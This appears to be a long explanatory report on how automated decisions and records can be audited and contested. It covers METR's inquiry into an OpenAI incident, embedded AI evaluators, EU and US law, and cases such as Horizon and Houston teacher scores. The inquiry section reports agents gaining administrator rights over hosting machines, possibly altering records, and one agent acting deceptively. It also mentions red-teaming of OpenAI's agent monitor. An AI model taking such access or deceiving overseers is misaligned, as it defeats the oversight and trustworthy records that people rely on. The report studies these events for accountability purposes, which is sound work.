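Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each set of data and accept the company's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by its own account agents had gained administrator rights over the machines hosting it by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered many entries, but cannot rule it out. A fingerprint of the board, deposited with an outsider before agents gained those rights, would have helped to show whether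 they had.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated these times themselves and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. The estimates were good enough to describe how the attack unfolded, but in at least one place the investigators could not tell whether a puzzling order of events was real or an error in the estimates.

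#### Testing completeness

The investigators' check on the transcripts is worth copying. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that probably wrote the message but not the action, in some cases because part of the transcript was missing. It found neither for the last one.

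From this they inferred that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the activity. The method works because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, much as the bank's list of payments could expose a gap in the welfare log. It cannot find activity that left no trace on the board, and the agents exchanged some files elsewhere.

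#### Reading with the help of a suspect

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down. The investigators could not question or rerun that model, so they could see what it had done but could not test what it would have done under other conditions.

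The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues could check only parts of it, and they had no time to read much of what some of their searches produced. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any reading agent lying, but are not confident that they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

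OpenAI supplied the records, the computing power and the model that read them. It raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which made the work possible. Using another company's model might have reduced the risk of a shared bias, though that model could have made its own mistakes.

#### The right to redact

OpenAI agreed from the start that the report could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but the company could remove anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

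The published report opens with a statement that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers know that someone who saw the missing material judged its importance, though they still have to trust that person's judgment.

Critics objected that an inquiry is not independent if the company under review sets the questions and dates, can cut the report and decides whether to invite the same people next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters more broadly that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

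Wijk and colleagues largely concede that they were under pressure. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. They say these considerations influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and consider the inquiry an excellent precedent.

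The Hugging Face inquiry set a precedent for a preliminary inspection. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said that a thorough investigation might take weeks or months, and that investigators would need to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Of these, the Hugging Face investigators could do only the interviews in the way METR had described. The critics are right that the terms ruled out the most important questions, including why the agents behaved as they did. But without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

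### What a regulator can demand

A regulator can inspect records without the company's invitation. Article 21 of the EU AI Act, *Cooperation with competent authorities*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give an authority, on a reasoned request, the information and documents needed to show that the system complies with the Act. The provider must also give access to the automatic logs, as far as it controls them. The authority chooses what to ask for, and the company has no right to edit the findings.

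If a welfare agency keeps the logs, the supplier of its matching software can truthfully answer an authority's request by saying it has none. The authority must then turn to the agency, which has its own duty to cooperate. The EU AI Act requires the authority to keep what it obtains confidential, so a successful request does not make the record public. For welfare systems, the duties in Article 21 of the Act are postponed to December 2027.

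The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, which many different products are built on, have applied since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a model's provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

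These powers could also help a national authority that is investigating a high-risk system but cannot get information about the model inside it. The authority can ask the AI Office, which under the EU AI Act (2024) has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant. In the welfare claimant's case, this might establish which version of a model drafted her letter, if the company that runs the model kept that information.

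The Commission could formally have asked for much that Wijk and colleagues lacked, but the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI described the main model in the attack as a research model not intended for release, so it is doubtful that the Commission's powers would have covered it. Investigators in a voluntary inquiry could at least examine that model's transcripts.

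### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord did not say how such reviews should work.

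Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Yet according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators already known to it controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival, and one proposal was to have company staff watch them work.

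More than 200 researchers signed an open letter setting minimum conditions, including control over findings and protection from retaliation. The letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, fits poorly with that condition because the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, is to lead.

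The terms that Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October are much better. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

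Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has started at this level with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A company may reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before sharing its most sensitive files. But this gives new evaluators a reason to avoid offending the company, since it decides whether they move to a higher level.

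OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

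Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI give its assessors far less access than an employee has. Six of its staff will spend four months there looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist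 yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The restriction on conversations matters because an evaluator can seldom tell from transcripts and code alone which ones deserve attention. An engineer who remembers an odd result can save the evaluator weeks, but may not want the employer to know they spoke. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

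Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This right is important because, if OpenAI refuses Apollo a set of transcripts, readers should at least be able to learn that the assessment has a gap. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted without being legally required to, but concludes that the pilot does not keep Altman's promise.

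Longer access has already produced results that a brief visit could hardly have. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. They published in October, before the November pilot began. METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misbehaviour when the stakes are high and one on the automation of research. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to all of this voluntarily, and neither has promised to let an evaluator who publishes something damaging return the following year.

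## Who may contest a record, and on what grounds

An evaluator who finds a fault in an AI company's safeguards has done much of their job once they publish it. Publicity isn't enough for a welfare claimant whose payment has been stopped, because the payment won't resume until someone with the power to restart it agrees that the agency made a mistake. She has to show what kind of mistake it was, and the agency or a court has to be obliged to hear her.

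### Three grounds of challenge

She could object that the record is false, that it is incomplete, or that it is accurate but the decision was still wrong. She would have to argue each objection differently, as changing a few facts in the welfare case shows.

If the employer's file describes another woman with the same name, the record wrongly attributes the wages to the claimant. A letter from the employer giving the other woman's date of birth would be strong evidence. The agency should then correct the claimant's data and decide again without the match.

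Suppose instead that she did work there for two days and phoned the agency to declare it, but nobody noted the call. Each entry in the file is true, yet a reader would conclude that she hid the income. She needs evidence from outside the file, such as a phone bill showing a nine-minute call to the agency's number. The remedy is to add the call to the record and review the decision.

In a third version, the file includes the call and the correct wages of €90, and the law lets claimants earn €100 a month without losing anything. No entry needs correcting. She needs the text of the law and a reviewer who can reverse the decision and award her the missed payments. If the software applies the wrong limit to everyone, the agency also has to fix it and look for other people it affected.

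An agency that grants the wrong remedy may consider the matter closed. If it corrects the claimant's data without reopening the decision, she still receives no payment. If a tribunal restores her payment but nobody corrects the data, the system may make the same match next month.

*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways in which an automated decision can go wrong. The data about a person may be inaccurate, incomplete, or accurate but irrelevant. The developers may have trained the system on poor data or misstated the law in its code. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. A tool that works with probabilities will make some errors even when no one makes a mistake. Most of these faults can occur when the claimant's own data is accurate, in which case a right to correct it would not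 help her.

### Who may bring a challenge

| Who | What they could contest in the welfare case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | All three kinds of error in her own case | Little time, money or knowledge of the system |
| A union or claimants' association | A fault that affects many members | It must show a right to act for them |
| The caseworker | Entries about her own conduct | She has no say over the claimant's payment |
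| The woman with the same name | Data about herself | She may not know that the file exists |
| A regulator | The agency's data and practices | It cannot pursue every case |

A representative body can pay for experts whom no single member could afford. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) arose from a suit that nine teachers and a teachers' union with over 6,100 members brought against the Houston school district. The district did not dispute the union's right to sue. In Europe, the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and countries may let such bodies act without that authorisation.

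A false entry in a file is not always enough to bring a claim in court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered a fault much like the agency's. The credit bureau TransUnion had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people because it compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. The Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business claim damages for the alerts. It held that the others had suffered no concrete harm because nobody outside the bureau had seen theirs. The Houston teachers wanted the court to stop a practice, not award damages, so they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

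The log entry "approved 10:32, CW-17" is personal data about the caseworker as well as the claimant. If a colleague used her login, she could ask the agency to correct the entry under the GDPR, which might matter a great deal if her manager blamed her for the decision. The claimant cannot always learn the caseworker's name. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only if the employees' rights were taken into account.

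The employer's position is weaker, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The employer could volunteer a correction to the agency, and would have good reason to if its carelessly prepared file had caused someone to lose her income.

### Citron's case for technological due process

The US Constitution forbids government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. For a welfare payment, this generally means the agency must give notice of what it intends to do and a chance to respond. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems were undermining both.

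She starts from a division in US administrative law. When an agency decides about one person, it owes that person notice and often a hearing. When it makes a general rule, it normally has to publish a draft and let the public comment. Software does both at once. Programmers who translate a rule into code have to interpret it and sometimes change it, and the altered rule then decides thousands of cases without anyone having debated it. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. It also subjected breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that federal and state law did not allow.

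Individual hearings are a poor defence against such faults. Colorado's system kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency could not tell people exactly why it had cut their benefits. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers. US law usually disqualifies officers for a personal or financial connection to the case, not for trusting software too much.

A claimant could overcome that faith by having an expert examine the code, but courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure to require. They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. If an examination costs $40,000 and the claimant's payment is worth $6,000 a year, a court that looks only at her case would probably refuse to require one. But if the same fault wrongly stops 300 such payments a year, finding it would save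 claimants $1.8 million annually, and the agency would pay for the examination only once.

Citron contrasts this with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), where nine students challenged their suspensions from school. Full hearings for nine students would have been cheap, but schools would have had to hold one for every later suspension too. Once software is corrected, applying the correction to later cases costs almost nothing. Courts should therefore count the benefit to everyone whose case the program will decide. This is a strong argument, but it depends on the agency repairing the program, because restoring one claimant's payment without changing the code doesn't help anyone else.

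She also proposes that systems record the facts and the rule behind every small decision, and who entered those facts. Hearing officers would receive training about their bias towards computers and would have to explain in detail how far they relied on the software's output. Agencies would publish source code, test systems on difficult invented cases, and leave decisions that require discretion to people.

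Her examples are mostly programs that apply written rules. Publishing the code of a system that learned its behaviour from data would reveal less, because its results depend heavily on numbers that no programmer wrote. Her proposals about notice and hearings would still apply to such a system. The constitutional argument applies only to public bodies, so someone turned down by a private lender has to rely on statutes.

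### What a usable challenge requires

The 2024 recommendations came out of a workshop that January where officials, technology companies, academics and advocates discussed how people could challenge government decisions. Under the recommendations, designers must plan for contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, before an agency buys a system. The agency should also be able to stop using a deployed system if its decisions prove impossible to challenge properly.

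Contesting a record starts with notice. The public should hear about a system before the agency adopts it, and each person should be told that software contributed to the decision about them. The notice must explain how the agency decided and what the person would have to show to contest the decision. For the welfare claimant, "our records indicate undeclared income" would not meet this requirement. If the agency's letter instead gave the employer, the dates and the amount, and told her that proof of a different date of birth would be relevant, she could begin her challenge the same day.

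She also needs access to the basis of the decision. Landau and colleagues want agencies to keep enough about each version of a system to reproduce any decision from the same inputs if someone challenges it. That is reasonable for matching software with fixed rules, but harder for a rented language model whose output varies. They also want contracts to stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

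If the law is broader than the software's criteria, people need to be able to raise facts the software ignores, as well as see the criteria. For example, if a statute provides treatment that is "medically necessary" and a program checks five indicators of necessity, a patient must be able to present a sixth. Similarly, the claimant should be able to show the tribunal that her wages were exempt even if the software has no field for exemptions.

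The requirement that hearings be timely comes from older case law. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenging the Machine* that the Supreme Court requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". A claimant who lives from one payment to the next may not be able to wait six months for a tribunal's decision, even a favourable one. The recommendations set no deadlines, but they include a call for agencies to simplify appeals, because contesting a cut already involves confusing paperwork and time away from work or caring for relatives, and few people on low incomes can find a lawyer.

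They also do not say that whoever hears the challenge must be able to change the result, although a challenge is of little use otherwise. They come close by including systems that only support human decisions. Their example is a loan officer whose rules forbid lending to anyone with a credit score of 580 or less. An officer who signs the refusal of an applicant scoring 580 could not have decided otherwise. A welfare caseworker who hears a claimant's challenge but may only confirm that the system's match exists would be just as powerless to help.

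### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston case tested whether people can challenge a number they cannot check. From 2011 the district rated many teachers with software from SAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99, although the difference was meaningless.

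The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20 to 25 per cent of them left in each of three school years. Education Week (2017) notes that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores, which the company treated as a trade secret. The district did not audit the scores. An expert for the teachers had much more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce them.

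The school district would not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake. It explained that changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found it striking that, as a result, no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to question its director, but an appeal court found this insufficient. The teachers had likewise received a general description of the scoring. The school district objected that it could not force SAS to give up its secrets. The judge answered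 that SAS could keep them, but if the policy could not work without secret scores, the district would have to drop it.

The teachers won only on this point, and only provisionally, since the judge let their procedural claim proceed to trial. He rejected their claim that the scores measured teaching so badly that using them was irrational, because the Constitution allows government to use imprecise measures. The teachers could therefore insist on checking whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but they had no constitutional remedy if a correctly calculated score was a poor measure of their teaching.

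The parties settled in October 2017, so no court made a final ruling, and nobody established how many scores were wrong. According to the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

### The claimant's rights in Europe

If the welfare agency were in the EU, the claimant could use four provisions, three in the GDPR and one in the AI Act.

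| Provision | What it gives her | Where it may fail her |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of the data about her and, for fully automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic | The agency may say that the caseworker decided |
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data, if necessary by adding her own statement | It does not reopen the decision |
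| GDPR, Article 22 | Protection from significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with three exceptions | If a statute permits the decision, her safeguards depend on that statute |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It gives no right to a new decision |

The GDPR normally gives an agency a month to respond to a request, and up to two months more if the request is complex. While the agency checks whether disputed data are accurate, the person concerned can ask it to restrict use of the data. If the agency corrects the data, it must normally tell the organisations to which it has sent them, such as a housing office.

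Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A welfare agency will usually rely on a statute, and in that case the GDPR requires "suitable measures" without listing those three rights. The claimant's lawyer would have to read the national law to find out what the claimant can demand.

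Article 86 fills a gap because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The agency could not cite the caseworker's approval as a reason to refuse her an explanation. The explanation would help her prepare a challenge, but she would need to bring it under another law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 and letting organisations refuse abusive access requests. The rulings on Uber, Ola and Dun & Bradstreet Austria apply the earlier wording, which the table also uses.

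### Drivers whose reviewers changed nothing

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this issue in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights* reports that Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit data trust, brought the appeals in support of members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal.

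In one case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts and said that its staff had checked the software's findings. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the court concluded that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Across the three cases, the court also found that several other decisions met the legal test, including how the companies assigned rides, set prices and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

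This reasoning would help the welfare claimant, because an approval in 40 seconds also looks symbolic. But the finding depended on the facts of that case, and a court might rule for the agency if it could show that caseworkers regularly rejected proposals after reading the file.

The drivers did not get the information immediately after winning their appeal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding what was relevant to explaining the decisions. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers' union, ADCU, adds in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that another €4,000 would accrue for each further day. The drivers had a data trust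 and a union to help them pursue Uber through two courts, and few welfare claimants have that support when they seek an explanation from an agency.

### An explanation, or the means to check it

In the case behind the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

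The firm's explanation to CK did not match what had happened. It disclosed a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, yet the operator had received an assessment bad enough to refuse her a contract costing €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court said CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value the firm gave each factor, and the ranges within which a value stayed the same. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

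The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives her a right to an explanation but does not adopt the expert's list. The firm must describe concisely how it used her data. A formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The firm must also explain the difference between the score it showed her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

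The Houston judge asked instead whether a teacher could verify her score, and a short plain description would not have satisfied him. Making a decision easy to understand and making it verifiable conflict to some extent. If the firm told CK that a longer period at her address would have changed the result, she would understand what had counted against her, but she would have to trust that this was true. An expert could check the claim with a formula and a year's worth of scores, but CK could not use them without an expert's help.

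The CJEU treats other people's data like trade secrets, so a court or the data protection authority decides how much of either CK may see. An Austrian provision generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This was incompatible with EU law, because a country may not decide in advance how to balance access against secrecy. Review by a court or authority could also let an expert check the explanation without exposing strangers' credit scores. This works only if the court or authority has the time and skill. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the case was still about what the firm had to tell her.

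### Correcting an inference

A date of birth is simple to correct because there is a right answer. An inference is harder, partly because the record contains two claims: for example, that the system inferred undeclared income, and that the claimant has undeclared income. If the claimant proves that she had none, only the first claim remains true. The agency should leave that claim in the log with a note of the correction, as courts do with a changed transcript, and remove the second from the data it uses for future decisions.

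If an inference came from a wrong input or a software error, the agency can fix the problem and run the calculation again. The Houston judge called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it by its own method, from the right data and with properly working software. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question. A person can show that a score is inaccurate in the judge's sense much as she would correct a fact, if she can see the data and someone can repeat the calculation.

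One person's case usually cannot show that a recorded probability was wrong. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists the "fraud probability score" among the things that drivers asked Ola to disclose. Suppose a welfare system gives 100 claimants an 80 per cent probability of undeclared income, and 80 of them have some. One of the other 20 could prove that she had none, but that would not show that the score was wrong. She could still object to the agency's continued use of it, because it was calculated without the evidence she has now supplied. If only 30 of the 100 had undeclared income, the score would be far too high for the group, but she could not discover this from her own file.

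The CJEU drew a similar line in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant who wanted to see his examination paper. His answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but he could not use the right of correction to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the paper's purpose was to show what he had known on the day. He could have asked for a correction if someone had mixed up the papers and attributed another candidate's answers to him, or if a comment misstated the examiner's view.

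The claimant's case of mistaken identity closely resembles that of the mixed-up papers, so she should be able to have the inference corrected. If the wages were hers and the system drew a harsh conclusion from them, Article 16 might let her add a statement to the file, but she would have to appeal to overturn the conclusion.

### Fifty years of credit disputes

US credit reporting shows what happens when millions of people use a right to dispute records. Landau and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when computers let banks pool information about borrowers and gave them the upper hand. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under the current version, a dispute runs as follows:

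1. The consumer tells a credit bureau, such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion, that an item is inaccurate or incomplete.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the lender or other company that supplied the item and passes on all relevant information.
3. The supplier investigates and reports back.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or up to 45 in some cases, the bureau confirms the item, corrects it, or deletes it if nobody can verify it.
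5. The bureau sends the consumer the result in writing within another five business days.
6. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file.

This is more precise than anything in the 2024 recommendations, and it gives consumers a definite date by which to expect an answer. In a study sent to Congress in December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission measured how often consumers have errors to dispute. Researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports from the three main bureaus. About 26 per cent found and disputed a potentially important error, and 21 per cent of all participants had at least one report changed. The change altered a credit score for 13 per cent, and for about 5 per cent the score improved enough that lenders might have offered them better terms.

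These figures are old, and a change does not prove an error, since bureaus must also delete items that nobody can verify. The participants also had help that most people lack. In a 2015 follow-up, the Commission asked 121 participants about disputes that had not ended as they wanted. Eighty-four still believed that their reports were wrong, and about half of those planned to give up.

Critics, including the National Consumer Law Center, complain that the dispute process is largely automated. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that credit bureaus reduced most disputes to short codes and sent them to suppliers through a shared computer system, generally without the letters and documents that consumers had enclosed. The system has been able to carry attachments since 2013, but a supplier can still answer by comparing the code with its own database, which confirms any error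 that began there. A welfare agency would make the same mistake if it reran the claimant's match against the same employer's file.

A US appeal court held in *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997) that a credit bureau may have to do more than repeat what the lender says. Enforcing this has been difficult. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations, in part by accepting suppliers' answers without proper scrutiny. Experian rejected the allegations.

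Credit bureaus have a problem with the volume of objections, which AI could make worse by writing them in bulk. Landau and colleagues want research on this risk and give the example of bots that flood an agency with comments on a proposed rule. If an organisation responds by using software to reject whatever looks mass-produced, it may turn away a claimant who used a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer.

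## Who must prove what when a record is disputed or missing

Even after a proper hearing, the evidence may not settle a claimant's case. Suppose the welfare agency has deleted the employer's file, the employer has gone out of business, and the claimant cannot show that she never worked there. The tribunal must still either restore her payment or leave it stopped, and it relies on rules about proof to decide which.

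### Burdens and presumptions

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a dispute. If the evidence doesn't show whether a claimant had undeclared income, she wins if the agency has to prove that she did, but loses if she has to prove that she was entitled to the payment. The law also sets how strong the proof must be. In most civil disputes, a party only has to show that something is more likely than not, while an English prosecutor has to make the court sure of guilt.

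A presumption requires a court to treat something as true until someone produces evidence against it. Presumptions save time on points that hardly anyone disputes, but whoever does dispute the point must produce evidence first. That requirement can decide the case when one side holds all the evidence, though it does little harm when both sides can get it.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly. According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for rebutting this presumption is low in principle, and once someone has done so, the party relying on the computer must prove that its output is reliable, to the criminal standard in a criminal trial. Yet *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note, calls the challenge frequently insurmountable, particularly when a large institution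 runs the system. These descriptions can both be right, because a challenger needs very little evidence, perhaps one known bug or a list of people who could edit the data, but that evidence is usually inside the institution. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the same point about needing access to the system.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting software in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover any cash shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money, and it also brought its own prosecutions for theft and false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

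A subpostmaster who suspected the software could print reports in the branch, but these did not show what had gone wrong inside Horizon. Fujitsu kept a fuller record in an archive of audit data. The Post Office could request a limited number of extracts each year before paying extra. Subpostmasters could not request them from Fujitsu, so in a prosecution the defence had to ask its opponent for the data, and had to know enough about the system to ask for the right things. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had made several requests for disclosure about Horizon, as infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* recounts, but did not get what they needed.

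Paying for experts to study Fujitsu's internal records took a civil claim by 555 people with outside funding. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. Fujitsu's staff had also been able to insert or change branch data without the subpostmaster knowing, and some of their entries could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had long denied that anyone could do this.

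Tamper-evident storage could have exposed later changes to the archive, but not a shortfall that Horizon had miscalculated in the first place.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The court wrote, in a passage that infolaw quotes, that the defendants "were inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden" of showing that the money was not missing. Each conviction made Horizon look more reliable, which weakened the next defendant's position. In 2024 Parliament took the unprecedented step of quashing most of the remaining convictions by statute.

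### Would the old rule have saved them?

The presumption has not always applied. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that English courts used to presume that mechanical instruments were in order, and that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 reversed this for computers in criminal cases. A prosecutor who wanted to use a computer's statement had to show that no misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output.

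The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the Post Office supported the change in its response to the Commission. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. Solicitors Journal calls the repeal fatal for the subpostmasters. Jo Hamilton, one of the subpostmasters whose convictions the Court of Appeal quashed, told Computer Weekly in *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have had to prove the computer was working.

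She is surely right about that, but it is doubtful that section 69 would have helped her much. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on a single computer. The Post Office prosecuted people on Capture's figures too, while section 69 was still law. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, before the repeal. According to Parallel Parliament, the letter overturning her conviction reached her in February 2026. These cases show that section 69 was not much of an obstacle to these prosecutions, although they do not show what happened at each trial, and a defendant who pleaded guilty may never have tested the computer evidence.

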